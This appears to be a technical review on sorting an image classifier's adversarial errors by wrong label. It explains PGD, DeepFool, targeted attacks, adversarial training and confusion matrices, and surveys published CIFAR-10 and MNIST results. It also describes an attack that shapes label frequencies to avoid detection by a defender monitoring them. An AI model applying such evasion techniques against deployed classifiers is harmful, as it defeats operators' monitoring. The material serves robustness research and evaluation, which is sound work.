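# Grouping the adversarial inputs of an image classifier by the wrong label they produce

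## Adversarial inputs, wrong labels and four ways to group them

An adversarial input is an image that someone has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that an image classifier gives it a wrong label. The introduction to *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the example of a panda picture that people still see as the same panda after the alteration, but that the classifier no longer labels "panda". Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues first reported the effect in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They also found that a change designed to mislead one neural network could mislead another trained on different pictures, so the failure was not specific to a single training run.

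A count of successful attacks does not show which wrong label the classifier gave each image. The classifier may label an attacked image of a cat as a dog, a frog or a truck, and these errors may need different fixes. Grouping adversarial inputs by wrong label is an attempt to use that information. A developer collects every attacked image that the model labelled "truck", looks for what the images have in common, and uses this to decide which training images to add, how to change the training, or which robustness checks to run.

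### From an image to a label

To a computer, an image is a list of numbers. CIFAR-10, a collection widely used in this field, holds colour photographs 32 pixels on a side. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue intensity between 0 and 255, so each photograph is a list of 3,072 numbers. The collection has 50,000 photographs for training and 10,000 for testing, in ten classes (airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship, truck).

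A classifier is a function from such a list to K scores, one for each of K classes. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, set out the usual notation. The raw scores z₁, …, z_K are the logits, and they can be any numbers, positive or negative. A formula named softmax then turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

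Researchers treat pᵢ as the probability that the image belongs to class i, and the label is the class with the highest probability. Suppose there are four classes, cat, dog, ship and truck, and a photograph of a cat gets the logits 2.0, 1.5, −1.0 and −0.5. The probabilities are then 57.5%, 34.9%, 2.9% and 4.7%, so the label is "cat".

Training requires a measure of how wrong an answer is, usually the cross-entropy loss, −log p_y, where y is the true label. The loss is near zero when the true class has almost all the probability and grows as that probability shrinks; for the cat above, it is 0.55. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to lower the loss on the training pictures. An attack keeps the weights fixed and changes the picture to raise the loss.

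### How an attack arrives at a wrong label

Anyone can turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog by painting over it, so a fair test needs a limit on the change, written ε (epsilon). Under the most common form, the L∞ bound, each number in the list may change by at most ε, and all of them may change at once. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argue in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that, because ordinary image files already discard differences smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range, a classifier should not change its answer over differences that small. In practice researchers allow more, often 8 steps on the 0–255 scale for CIFAR-10, about 3% of the range. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that such bounds match real threats poorly. They defend using them because the bounds are exact, and because a model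 that fails under a small bound will almost certainly fail under looser conditions too.

Within the bound the attacker looks for the picture with the highest loss. Calculus supplies the gradient, which gives for each of the 3,072 numbers the effect of a small increase on the loss. (Computing it requires the model's weights, which a developer testing her own model has.) Goodfellow and colleagues took a single step: they moved every number by ε in whichever direction raised the loss. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, repeats the idea in smaller steps, and it became the standard attack after Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, built their training method on it. It goes as follows:

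1. Start from a random point within the bound around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every number by a fixed step α, upwards where the gradient is positive and downwards where it is negative.
4. Wherever a number has strayed more than ε from its original value, pull it back to the limit. This is the "projection".
5. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of rounds, then read off the label.

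One round is x′ = Π(x + α · sign(∇L)), where Π is the pulling-back step. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with ε = 8, α = 2 and seven rounds, and tested with twenty rounds. If the attack shifts the logits of the cat above to 1.4, 1.9, −0.9 and −0.4, the classifier gives "dog" a probability of 56.6% and "cat" 34.3%, so its label is wrong. The loss has risen from 0.55 to 1.07.

This attack is untargeted, so it succeeds with any wrong label. The loss in step 2 contains only the probability of the true class, so the attack doesn't aim for a particular wrong one. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a class t in advance, pushes up the probability of t, and succeeds only if the label becomes t. Carlini and Wagner reported results for a random target, the easiest target and the hardest target. *Evaluating a Simple Retraining Strategy as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (Thakur,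 Ding and Li, 2020) used a targeted attack that aimed each image at the class the model held least likely. Grouping those images by wrong label would mostly recover the targets chosen for the attack. The wrong labels from untargeted attacks do carry information about the model, because some classes come up more often than others (target skew). This is partly because the gradient favours classes that already score well.

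Even then, the wrong label depends on the attack run as well as the image. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times around single photographs and found end points that were far apart but had nearly equal losses. Since the loss does not depend on which wrong class gained probability, two end points with equal loss may well have different labels. Carlini and Wagner describe an untargeted attack as a faster and often less accurate substitute for trying every target and keeping the successful result closest to the original image.

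### Adversarial training in outline

The main defence is to train on adversarial inputs. For each batch of training photographs, the program first runs the attack against the current weights, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered photographs, using their true labels. Mądry and colleagues formulated this as choosing the weights that minimise the average, over the training photographs, of the largest loss that any change within the bound can cause. PGD approximates that largest loss. Each time a photograph is reused, the attack starts from a new random point and runs against updated weights, so it produces a new adversarial input.

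The gain is large but far from complete. Their wide CIFAR-10 network reached 95.2% accuracy after ordinary training. After adversarial training, it labelled 87.3% of unaltered test pictures correctly, and 45.8% under a twenty-round PGD attack. The last figure is its robust accuracy, the share of images still labelled correctly under a stated attack. The attack must be stated because the figure depends on it, and the same network scored 50.0% with seven rounds. Under the twenty-round attack, more than half of the pictures still get a wrong label, and a developer might sort these.

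### Four groupings of the same errors

The record to sort from is a confusion matrix under attack, a table with true labels as rows and the model's labels as columns. This invented one has 100 attacked images from each of four classes:

| True label | Labelled cat | Labelled dog | Labelled ship | Labelled truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 40 | 45 | 5 | 10 |
| Dog | 38 | 50 | 4 | 8 |
| Ship | 6 | 2 | 70 | 22 |
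| Truck | 4 | 3 | 18 | 75 |

The diagonal, from 40 at the top to 75 at the bottom, shows how many images the model still labelled correctly. They total 235 of 400, a robust accuracy of just under 59%, and the other 165 are errors.

The off-diagonal entries in a column form a wrong-label group, which contains all the inputs that received the same wrong label, whatever they really show. There are 48 under "cat", 50 under "dog", 27 under "ship" and 40 under "truck". This grouping helps readers see what images with a given label may really show. Under this attack, the model labelled 115 images "truck", and 40 of them, about a third, were something else.

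Each row shows how fragile a class is. The classifier mislabels cats 60 times in 100, dogs 50, ships 30 and trucks 25. The lowest robust accuracy of any class is called the worst-class robust accuracy. Here it is 40%, for cats, which can't be seen from the average of 59%.

Each cell off the diagonal is a label pair, such as cat → dog. The direction matters, since cat → dog has 45 members and dog → cat has 38. Grouping by pair suits a developer who cares about one particular mistake. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a malware detector, where calling a malicious program harmless may be the only error that matters. With K classes there are K × (K − 1) pairs, which is 12 here and 90 for CIFAR-10. The number soon becomes unmanageable as K grows.

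The last grouping merges related classes into superclasses and counts the errors in each block of cells. If cat and dog are grouped as animals and ship and truck as vehicles, 83 errors label one animal as the other and 40 label one vehicle as the other, while 27 label an animal as a vehicle and 15 label a vehicle as an animal. About three quarters of the errors stay within a superclass. A developer can use these counts to see whether the model confuses things that look alike or makes stranger mistakes.

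All four groupings divide the same 165 errors but suggest different follow-up work. Cats and dogs mistaken for each other make up 83 of the errors, just over half, as both the block and the two cells show. Sorting by wrong label splits this confusion in two, putting the cats in the group "dog" and the dogs in the group "cat". It also combines errors that probably have different causes. The group "truck" contains 22 ships, which share a large man-made body and straight edges with trucks, and 18 cats and dogs, which are unlikely to be mistaken for trucks for the same reason. Some groups are also more mixed than others, with 90% of "dog" coming from a single class, compared with 55% of "truck".

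Real tables are uneven in this way. In *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training*, Tian, Kuang and colleagues (2021) attacked an adversarially trained model with a strengthened form of PGD, using the 1,000 cat photographs in the CIFAR-10 test set. The model still labelled 262 of them correctly. It labelled 254 as dogs, 139 as frogs, 113 as deer, 82 as birds and 53 as horses, and only 97 as any of the four vehicle classes. Before any attack, the same model had already mislabelled 290 of these cats, 88 of them as dogs. A count of wrong labels under attack therefore includes some ordinary mistakes. A careful study separates them, because mistakes the model makes without an attack may need a different fix.

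### A group and a fault

A wrong-label group is based only on the model's outputs, so anyone with the table can draw it up without looking inside the model. A fault is the underlying cause, in the model or its training data, that makes a set of inputs fail. Examples are a shortage of dark cats in the training photographs or a learned link between grey backgrounds and vehicles. Programmers similarly distinguish a failure, which is a wrong output, from the fault, which is the line of code that causes it. One faulty line can produce thousands of failures. A neural network has no such line to find, so researchers have to infer its faults from the pattern of failures.

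*Learning-Based Testing for Deep Learning* (2025) follows earlier work by Gao and colleagues in calling each pair of correct and wrong labels a "fault type". A handwritten 7 read as a 1 belongs to the type 7 → 1, and ten digits allow 90 types. This makes types easy to count, but the number of possible types depends only on the number of classes, however many causes the errors have.

*Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) estimates the number of faults in a model without fixing that number beforehand. The researchers gathered the unaltered images that a model mislabelled and described each by 512 numbers taken from another image-recognition network, plus its true and wrong labels. They then used an algorithm to find feature clusters, which are groups of failing images that lie close together in a network's internal representation, and treated each cluster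 as a proxy for a fault. On CIFAR-10 they found 187 clusters for one model and 177 for another, about twice the 90 label pairs. On handwritten digits they found 85 for one network and 137 for another, so the count depends on the model as well as on the classes.

To check whether the pictures in a cluster had a common cause, they retrained each CIFAR-10 model on its usual data plus 85% of one cluster, then tested it on the remaining 15%. Averaged over the ten largest clusters, the two retrained models correctly labelled 67% and 69% of the held-out pictures, against 28% and 30% of the pictures in other clusters. Part of that gap is unavoidable, because pictures in a cluster resemble one another and training on near-copies helps. But the gap should have been small if the clusters were arbitrary. The result makes it likely that one label pair often covers several faults, at least for ordinary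 mistakes. The experiment did not include adversarial inputs.

Tian and colleagues took 200 cat images that their model labelled as dogs under attack, removed every dog from the training set and retrained. Under attack, the retrained model correctly labelled 119 of the 200 as cats and gave the other 81 a different wrong label. The problem for the 119 was confusion between cats and dogs, while the other 81 seem to be images that an attack would have pushed to one wrong label or another. So even the finest of the four groupings, a single label pair, can contain inputs that respond differently to the same intervention.

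### The procedure, and the assumption under it

The method is a loop of attacking the classifier, sorting the results into the matrix, choosing a group and acting on it. The attack should be untargeted and thorough. Carlini and colleagues recommend trying about ten random starting points and checking that doubling the number of rounds does not produce more successes. An attack that stops early will leave groups too small. One can choose a group by its size, the seriousness of the mistake or its uniformity. In the invented example, "dog" is the largest and most uniform group, but "truck" would come first if wrongly predicting "truck" were the more serious mistake.

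A developer can act on the group by adding training pictures, changing the adversarial training, or adding a check such as a targeted attack aimed at "truck". Any new training pictures that are adversarial inputs need their true labels, which are normally the labels of the images the attacker started from. Thakur and colleagues proposed a nearest-neighbour search to recover the label when the original image is missing.

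The second attack must generate new inputs against the repaired model, because accuracy on stored adversarial images doesn't measure robustness. Thakur and colleagues added 50,000 adversarial images to the CIFAR-10 training data and retrained the network, which then labelled about 90% of the adversarial test images correctly. But when they attacked the retrained network with the same two methods as before, DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack, each again fooled it 99% of the time. Retraining may still have helped. Both methods search for the smallest change that works, with no fixed limit ε on its size, so they should succeed often against almost any model. For such attacks, Carlini and colleagues advise reporting the size of the change.

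The second attack also should not just repeat the one used in training. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on large single-step changes learned to handle those but had no resistance to PGD. PGD can also overstate a model's robustness. In *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks* (2021), four defended models, some with unusually large logits and one with logits all close to zero, looked considerably more robust under standard PGD than under stronger attacks. A common safeguard is AutoAttack, introduced in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), which runs four different attacks and counts an image as robust only if all of them fail. Two of the four may succeed on the same image with different wrong labels, so the developer needs a rule for which label to use for grouping,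 and has to apply the same rule before and after the repair.

After a change, a developer needs to recheck the whole table, not just the chosen column. When Tian and colleagues gave their cat photographs white backgrounds, the number labelled as dogs under attack fell from 254 to 136, but the number labelled as airplanes rose from 34 to 76. Correct answers rose from 262 to 403, so the change was an improvement overall. A developer would have overrated it by looking only at the dog count, or thought it a mistake by looking only at the airplane count.

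The loop saves work only if inputs that share a wrong label also share a cause, and therefore a remedy. Otherwise, grouping by wrong label only organizes the errors. If the inputs mislabeled "truck" share a cause, one well-chosen batch of training pictures should reduce the number of both ships (now 22) and animals (now 18) in that group in the next attack. If they don't, the classifier may label the ships correctly but still label the cats and dogs as trucks or give them another wrong label.

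## What the mathematics of an attack says about the wrong label

Whether inputs with the same wrong label share a cause depends partly on how the attack produced that label. The gradient used in PGD has a simple form that shows how strongly the first step pushes an image towards each wrong class.

### The gradient is a mixture of pushes

Most classifiers end in a linear layer. The earlier layers turn the image x into a shorter list of numbers h, its internal representation. The last layer holds a weight vector w_k and a constant b_k for each class k, and computes the logit z_k = w_k · h + b_k. Call the true class i. In terms of the logits, the cross-entropy loss is

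L = −z_i + log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

A small increase in the logit of a wrong class j raises this loss at the rate p_j. A small increase in the true class's logit changes it at the rate p_i − 1, which is negative. The gradient with respect to h is therefore

∇_h L = Σ_{j≠i} p_j w_j − (1 − p_i) w_i

The probabilities add up to 1, so 1 − p_i equals the sum of all the wrong p_j, and the expression simplifies to

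∇_h L = Σ_{j≠i} p_j (w_j − w_i)

Multiplying this by Jᵀ, where J is the table of rates at which each entry of h changes with each pixel, gives the gradient with respect to the pixels: ∇_x L = Jᵀ Σ_{j≠i} p_j (w_j − w_i).

Each difference w_j − w_i is the direction in h that raises class j fastest relative to the true class. An untargeted attack therefore starts with a mixture of K − 1 targeted pushes, weighted by the probabilities the model already gives the wrong classes. If the true class has probability 0.90 and three wrong classes have 0.08, 0.015 and 0.005, their weights in the mixture are 80%, 15% and 5%. (PGD under the L∞ bound then keeps only the sign of the total at each pixel, so a class with a small weight can still decide the direction at some pixels.)

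The scale of the logits affects these weights but not the labels. Doubling every logit keeps the ranking of the classes but squares the ratios between their probabilities, which changes the weights in the example to about 96%, 3% and less than 1%. With very large logits, p_i rounds to 1 and the computed gradient rounds to zero. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* reports a defended CIFAR-10 model on which this happened at almost every pixel. PGD was ineffective until the researchers divided the logits by a constant, which changed none of the model's decisions.

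### Are untargeted attacks really targeted?

Hou, Han and Li (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness with Self-Paced Hard-Class Pair Reweighting*, use a shorter version of this gradient to explain why some wrong labels are so common. Their Lemma 1 concerns an "oracle" model, which labels every unaltered image correctly, and gives the gradient as Σ_{j≠i} p_j w_j, backpropagated to the pixels, with no w_i term.

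The proof derives the full expression, including the term (p_i − 1) w_i, and then deletes that term on the grounds that an oracle has p_i = 1. But if p_i is 1, every other probability is 0, so the rest of the gradient vanishes too. A correct label requires only that p_i be the largest probability. In the example above, the deleted w_i has a coefficient of −0.10, equal in magnitude to the sum of the other three coefficients, and this equality holds however confident the model becomes.

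The error changes the direction of the push, but the paper's main point still holds because the correct formula also weights each wrong class by its probability. If the weight vectors for cat and dog are nearly the same, the classifier will probably give "dog" a high probability on a cat photograph, but w_dog − w_cat will be short. Similarity between two classes therefore raises the probability and shortens the vector it multiplies, which the lemma does not account for.

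Hou and colleagues extend the lemma to labels by writing each logit as the product of the length of w_j, the length of h, and the cosine of the angle between them. If all the weight vectors are equally long, the most likely wrong class is the one whose weight vector makes the smallest angle with the image's representation. In three networks trained on CIFAR-10, they found the lengths nearly equal (from 1.08 to 1.13 in the smallest network). They call the wrong classes at small angles "hard-class pairs" and conclude that "untargeted adversaries are actually targeted" at these classes. The conclusion fits their count, in which over 40% of attacked dog photographs were classified as cats, and they built a training method on it.

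The algebra supports the weaker claim that the first step leans towards the classes to which the model already gives a high probability. As they note, the attack becomes fully targeted only when a single wrong class has a non-zero weight. A weight of 80% comes fairly close. If the same 10% of probability were spread evenly over nine wrong classes, no class would stand out as a target.

They also cite Carlini and Wagner's description of untargeted attacks as a shortcut to finding the closest target class, but omit the warning that this shortcut is often less accurate. The warning matters here because the most likely wrong class isn't necessarily the closest one.

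### The likeliest class and the nearest class

For a linear model the distances have an exact formula, which Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, used to build an attack. Suppose for the moment that the weight vectors act directly on the pixels. The smallest change that lifts class j level with the true class has length

d_j = (z_i − z_j) / ‖w_i − w_j‖

The numerator is the gap between the two scores, and the denominator is the rate at which the gap closes as the image moves straight towards the boundary. Suppose wrong class A has a gap of 2 and a weight difference of length 1, while wrong class B has a gap of 3 and a weight difference of length 2. The distance to A is 2.0 and the distance to B is 1.5. Softmax gives A about 2.7 times the probability of B, even though B is nearer. If the attacker may change the image by up to 1.75, B is the only wrong label the attack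 can produce.

The nearest class also depends on how the change is measured. The formula above uses straight-line distance. Under the L∞ bound, the denominator becomes the sum of the absolute entries of w_i − w_j. For example, suppose two classes both have a gap of 3, with weight differences of (2, 0) and (1.3, 1.3). By straight-line distance they lie 1.5 and 1.63 away, so the class with (2, 0) is nearer. Under L∞ the distances are 1.5 and 1.15, and the order reverses.

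A deep network has curved boundaries, so DeepFool works in rounds. It replaces each boundary with a flat approximation at the current image, moves to the nearest one, and repeats until the label changes. The nearest class can change from round to round. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues say the procedure is not guaranteed to find the smallest change, but it finds much smaller changes than a single step along the sign of the gradient. On one CIFAR-10 network, its changes averaged 2.3% of the length of the image, against 12% for the single step. Part of that difference comes from measuring in straight-line distance, which suits DeepFool better. The two methods can still produce the same wrong label, as in the paper's opening illustration, where both change the label from whale to turtle.

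### Same image, same bound, different label

The classes A and B also show how the details of an attack can decide the label. Suppose the image consists of two numbers. Raising the first by 1 raises A's score by 1 relative to the true class, and raising the second by 1 raises B's by 2. The starting gaps are still 2 for A and 3 for B, and the attacker may move the image by at most 2.5 in straight-line distance. Each attack starts from the unaltered image, and each except DeepFool takes steps of fixed length along its gradient.

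| Attack | What happens | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, one step of 2.5 | A narrowly passes the true class; B falls just short | A |
| Cross-entropy, ten steps of 0.25 | B passes the true class at the eighth step | B |
| Margin loss, ten steps of 0.25 | The image moves straight towards A | A |
| DeepFool | The image moves straight to B's boundary, 1.5 away | B |

A ten-step attack on cross-entropy produces a different label because it recomputes the gradient after each step. B starts with the lower probability, but its gap closes faster, so its weight in the mixture grows. After six steps, B is the more likely of the two wrong classes.

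The margin loss, −z_i + max_{j≠i} z_j, involves only the highest-scoring wrong class, which at the start is A. Its gradient therefore gives A a weight of 100% and B none. Moving towards A doesn't raise B's score, so the attack keeps moving towards A. Under the tighter bound of 1.75 it would fail, even though a perturbation within that bound could produce the label B.

Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) analyse this kind of failure in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, using an example in which the random starting point decides the outcome. The image is a single number and the model is linear. Moving left eventually produces one wrong label, while moving right raises the score of another wrong class but never enough to exceed the true class's score. An attack with the margin loss keeps moving in the direction it starts in, so it fails from half the starting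 points, and at least one of two attempts succeeds 75% of the time.

They then drew a million random linear classifiers with three classes. On images where a successful change existed, two attempts succeeded in 96.2% of cases. The rate was 92.4% when only one wrong class was within reach and 100% when both were. They counted successes but not labels, so the 100% rate doesn't show which of the two wrong labels each attempt produced.

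Their remedy, MultiTargeted, runs a separate attack for each wrong class and maximises z_j − z_i each time. They prove that these K − 1 runs always find the best attack if the model is linear throughout the permitted region. Real networks are only approximately linear. On the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, MultiTargeted reduced accuracy to 44.05%, against 44.51% for ordinary PGD with the same amount of computation. On the same group's network for handwritten digits, ordinary PGD was slightly more effective, reducing accuracy to 88.21% against 88.43% for MultiTargeted. Gowal and colleagues attribute this to curvature, because the digit network behaved much less like a linear model near the test images than the CIFAR-10 networks did.

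Larger comparisons show the same pattern. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* compares an untargeted attack with a version that tries nine target labels in turn. The targeted version lowered robust accuracy further in 35 of 36 tests on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes) and ImageNet (a much larger one with 1,000). The difference was usually one to four percentage points, but it was 12.5 on one model. The targeted version had nine runs per image and the untargeted one had five, so some of the advantage may come from the extra runs. Even so, the untargeted attack failed on some images that can be changed to get a wrong label, and these would be missing from every group.

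*Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) reports that the margin loss was the most reliable on average but did worse than cross-entropy on some models. Switching from cross-entropy to another loss partway through a run beat either loss alone. Carlini and colleagues recommend trying both untargeted and targeted attacks, because lowering the true class's score and raising another's are different operations.

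### An attack that chooses its own distribution of labels

An attacker can also set the sizes of the groups deliberately. *Extending Adversarial Attacks to Produce Adversarial Class Probability Distributions* (Vadillo, Santana and Lozano, 2020) describes an attack that fools the model on individual inputs while making the labels as a whole follow a distribution chosen in advance. The attacker can use this to hide from a defender who watches label frequencies, by making each label occur as often as it does on ordinary inputs.

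The attack relies on a transition matrix T, in which the entry t_ij is the probability of sending an input from class i to class j. For each input it goes as follows:

1. Run a targeted attack at every class and note which ones succeed within the bound. These are the reachable classes.
2. Take the row of T for the input's true class, set the unreachable entries to zero, and rescale the rest so that they add up to 1.
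3. Draw a target at random with those probabilities and use the altered input already made for it.

The matrix T comes from a linear program, a standard method for finding the best values under linear constraints. The main constraint is that the original class frequencies multiplied by T must equal the desired ones. The program also keeps the diagonal entries of T small, since each one is the probability that an input stays in its own class. The researchers tried four versions. The simplest uses only the class frequencies, and the others also use measurements of which classes real inputs can reach.

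Their experiments use spoken commands, not photographs. The classifier sorts one-second recordings into 12 classes: ten words such as "yes" and "stop", plus silence and unknown. They fitted each matrix on 500 recordings per class, tested it on 500 others, and repeated this for 100 randomly drawn target distributions. In the main experiment, with a targeted form of DeepFool, an attacker free to pick any target could fool the model on 87.5% of recordings at a moderate bound. Three versions came within half a percentage point of that while steering the labels toward the desired distributions. The version that most closely matched those distributions fooled the model on 79.7% of recordings.

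At that bound and above, the three better-informed versions missed the desired share of a class by about 3 percentage points on average, and by less than 9 for the worst class. The average share with 12 classes is only 8.3%, so these versions did control the shares, but only roughly. Their control weakened at tighter bounds because they could reach fewer classes.

The model therefore limits the attacker's choice of wrong label but does not determine it. Before steering the labels, Vadillo and colleagues ran four ordinary attacks on the same classifier and found that different attacks can produce similar label distributions, which suggests that part of the pattern comes from the model. But a wrong-label group also depends on the attack, including its loss, steps and bound. If the group "truck" shrinks after a repair, a developer should attack its former members again with "truck" as the target.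 If many of them are still classified as trucks, the repair has mostly diverted the untargeted attack to other labels and left the weakness in place.

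## Measured wrong labels on small sets of classes

Only measurement can show which wrong labels a model favours and which images receive them. Five studies published between 2020 and 2022 attacked image classifiers and tabulated the resulting wrong labels, four mainly on CIFAR-10 and one on handwritten digits. In several of the tables, the models mostly confuse animals with other animals and vehicles with other vehicles. In others, errors from nearly every class go to one or two labels.

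### Animals with animals, vehicles with vehicles

Tian and colleagues used PGD to attack adversarially trained models on six image datasets, including CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house-number digits) and STL-10 (ten classes of animals and vehicles). On all six, a model that often labelled one class as another also tended to make the reverse mistake often. The classes confused in this way usually had similar shapes or belonged to the same superclass. The SVHN model often confused the digits 6 and 8, for example, while the STL-10 model almost never labelled a dog as a truck.

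The same pattern appears across many ways of training a robust model. *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks* averages the confusion matrices of 19 published CIFAR-10 models, attacked with a self-tuning form of PGD (ε = 8/255, 100 rounds). The averaged matrix had only a few large cells and was again largely symmetric. The main pairs of confused classes were cat and dog, automobile and truck, airplane and ship, deer and frog, and deer and bird. The researchers note that the last three pairs often share backgrounds.

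An experiment by Tian and colleagues supports the idea that backgrounds affect which classes a model confuses. They added coloured backgrounds to handwritten digits so that some classes, such as 2 and 3, shared a background and others did not. After adversarial training, attacks tended to make the model confuse classes that shared a background. The effect was much weaker on unattacked digits. Two classes can be alike to a model for reasons unrelated to the objects, so a developer trying to separate airplanes from ships may need pictures with unusual backgrounds more than extra pictures of airplanes.

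Some errors in these cells are also debatable. The 19-model study shows images that every model labelled correctly before the attack and gave the same wrong label after it. For example, the attack changed the label of a ship in the air to "airplane". It also changed the labels of an ambulance and a golf cart from "automobile" to "truck", and a person might hesitate over the golf cart too.

In *Clustering Effect of (Linearized) Adversarial Robust Models*, Bai, Yan and colleagues (2021) compared ordinary and adversarial training of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They attacked both networks with 20 steps of PGD at ε = 8/255. On the adversarially trained network, the attack readily changed one animal label to another but almost never changed a vehicle label to an animal label. This division between animals and vehicles was clearer than on the ordinary network. They also ran targeted attacks at each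 of the nine wrong labels and concluded that crossing between these superclasses is harder, especially on the robust network. This suggests that the division does not arise only because untargeted attacks produce whichever wrong label is easiest to reach.

To look for a cause, Bai and colleagues removed the non-linear parts of each network, leaving one direction in pixel space for each class. In the robust network, the directions for any two animals nearly coincided, as did those for any two vehicles, while animal and vehicle directions were nearly opposite. The stripped network only roughly approximates the real one, but they found the same clustering in a model that was linear from the start. The clustering doesn't fully explain the near-empty cells. By the distance formula for linear models, a given gap between two classes' scores puts the boundary closer when their directions are opposed.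 If attacks across superclasses still fail, the gap is presumably much larger.

Cells near zero can also add up. In the cat row of Tian and colleagues, no single vehicle label took more than 34 of the 1,000 images, which is hard to see on a colour-coded grid, but the four together took more than "bird" did. The row also allows a comparison with the model's ordinary mistakes on the same cats:

| Wrong label | Share of 290 errors before the attack | Share of 738 errors under attack |
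|---|---|---|
| Dog | 30% | 34% |
| Frog | 22% | 19% |
| Bird | 15% | 11% |
| Deer | 13% | 15% |
| Horse | 5% | 7% |
| Any vehicle | 14% | 13% |

The attack multiplied the number of errors by two and a half, but no wrong label's share of them changed by more than about four percentage points. This fits the formula for the gradient, in which each wrong class is weighted by the probability it already has. If other classes behave the same way, a developer could predict much of a robust model's table from its ordinary mistakes. However, this result comes from one class and one model, trained with a variant of adversarial training called TRADES.

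### Where the symmetry fails

The most detailed table comes from Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Diagnosing Vulnerability under Adversarial Attacks*. They trained an ordinary network on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, and attacked it with forty rounds of PGD. The bound was 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, far looser than the usual one for CIFAR-10. For each digit they give the share of misclassified images that received each wrong label. Some pairs are nearly symmetric, but many are not:

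| Digits | First labelled as second | Second labelled as first |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 9 | 53.5% | 47.5% |
| 7 and 9 | 22.5% | 16.2% |
| 3 and 5 | 77.0% | 38.6% |
| 0 and 6 | 39.3% | 13.8% |
| 6 and 5 | 65.8% | 11.5% |
| 5 and 9 | 39.1% | 4.5% |
| 8 and 3 | 38.0% | 4.5% |

One measure of the asymmetry is the sum of the absolute differences between the two directions over all 45 pairs of digits, divided by the total of all the cells. A symmetric table would score 0%, and a table in which each pair was confused in only one direction would score 100%. With each digit weighted equally, this table scores about 45%.

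Zheng and colleagues think the common wrong labels are digits that can be drawn by reusing strokes of the original digit. They built a generator that turns the information in each layer of the network into a picture of a digit. For a 0 that the network labelled as 6, the pictures changed gradually from layer to layer, and the final 6 kept most of the outline of the 0. For a 7 labelled as 3, the final picture was a curved version of the 7. Shared strokes could explain why these pairs are common, but not why one direction dominates, since a 5 and a 6 share the same strokes whichever is the original.

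The MNIST table of Tian and colleagues was roughly symmetric, so the digits alone cannot explain the difference. Their model was adversarially trained and still labelled more than 95% of images correctly under attack, so its errors came from a small minority of digits, probably the ambiguous ones. An ordinary network is much easier to fool. The attack can push even a clearly written 6 over some boundary, and the boundary it crosses first need not be related to where a clearly written 5 would go. This explanation is tentative, because the two studies also differ in other respects and Tian and colleagues judged symmetry from the colours of the grid without calculating a score.

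### A large cell or a large column

The wrong-label groups in the digit table differ greatly in size. With equal weight for each digit, "5" receives 20% of all the errors and "0" receives 2%. A group can be large because one or two classes resemble the label, which produces one or two large cells in the label's column of the confusion matrix. It can also be large because images of nearly every class receive the label, which produces large values throughout the column.

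If the errors for each digit were spread evenly over the nine wrong labels, each label would receive 11.1% of them. The label "5" receives 77.0% of the misclassified threes and 65.8% of the misclassified sixes, but an average of only 8.3% of the errors from the other seven digits, which is less than an even share. The label "9", the third-largest group, averages 7.5% once its largest cells are removed. Both groups are large because particular digits resemble a 5 or a 9.

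Valentim, Lourenço and Antunes (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness Assessment of NeuroEvolution Approaches*, found columns of the other kind. They attacked six undefended CIFAR-10 models, one designed by people and five produced by evolutionary search, which repeatedly modifies designs and keeps the best. All six labelled between 93% and 98% of the unaltered test images correctly. Fifty rounds of PGD without the random start reduced their accuracy to zero at ε = 8/255.

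All six models failed completely, but their wrong labels followed different patterns. The hand-designed network spread the errors from each class over many labels, though most went to "bird" and "cat". The same two labels dominated in NSGA-M, an evolved network. In three related evolved networks, "cat" was the most common wrong label and "dog" the second most common. The remaining network, DENSER, mostly labelled animals as other animals and vehicles as other vehicles, so the division into superclasses can appear without adversarial training.

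*Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms* (2025) reports that a CIFAR-10 classifier labelled generated airplane images as birds or cats in over 60% of attacks. Birds resemble airplanes in shape and often in background, so the bird labels may be an ordinary confusion between two similar classes. Cats lack that resemblance, so "cat" looks more like a label the classifier gives to adversarial images whatever their original class.

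Targeted attacks can test how easy a label is to reach. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) reports results for five target labels on CIFAR-100, using an attack prepared with CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Across three architectures, the attack succeeded 91% to 96% of the time for "bicycle", the easiest label, and 15% to 27% for "road", the hardest. "Cup" was always fourth, while "motorcycle" and "tiger" swapped second and third place. The researchers suggest that some classes depend on features such as colour, which are hard to imitate with adversarial changes. The similar order across architectures suggests that how easily a label is reached depends partly on the class and the training data, though an easily reached label isn't necessarily the one that untargeted attacks produce most often.

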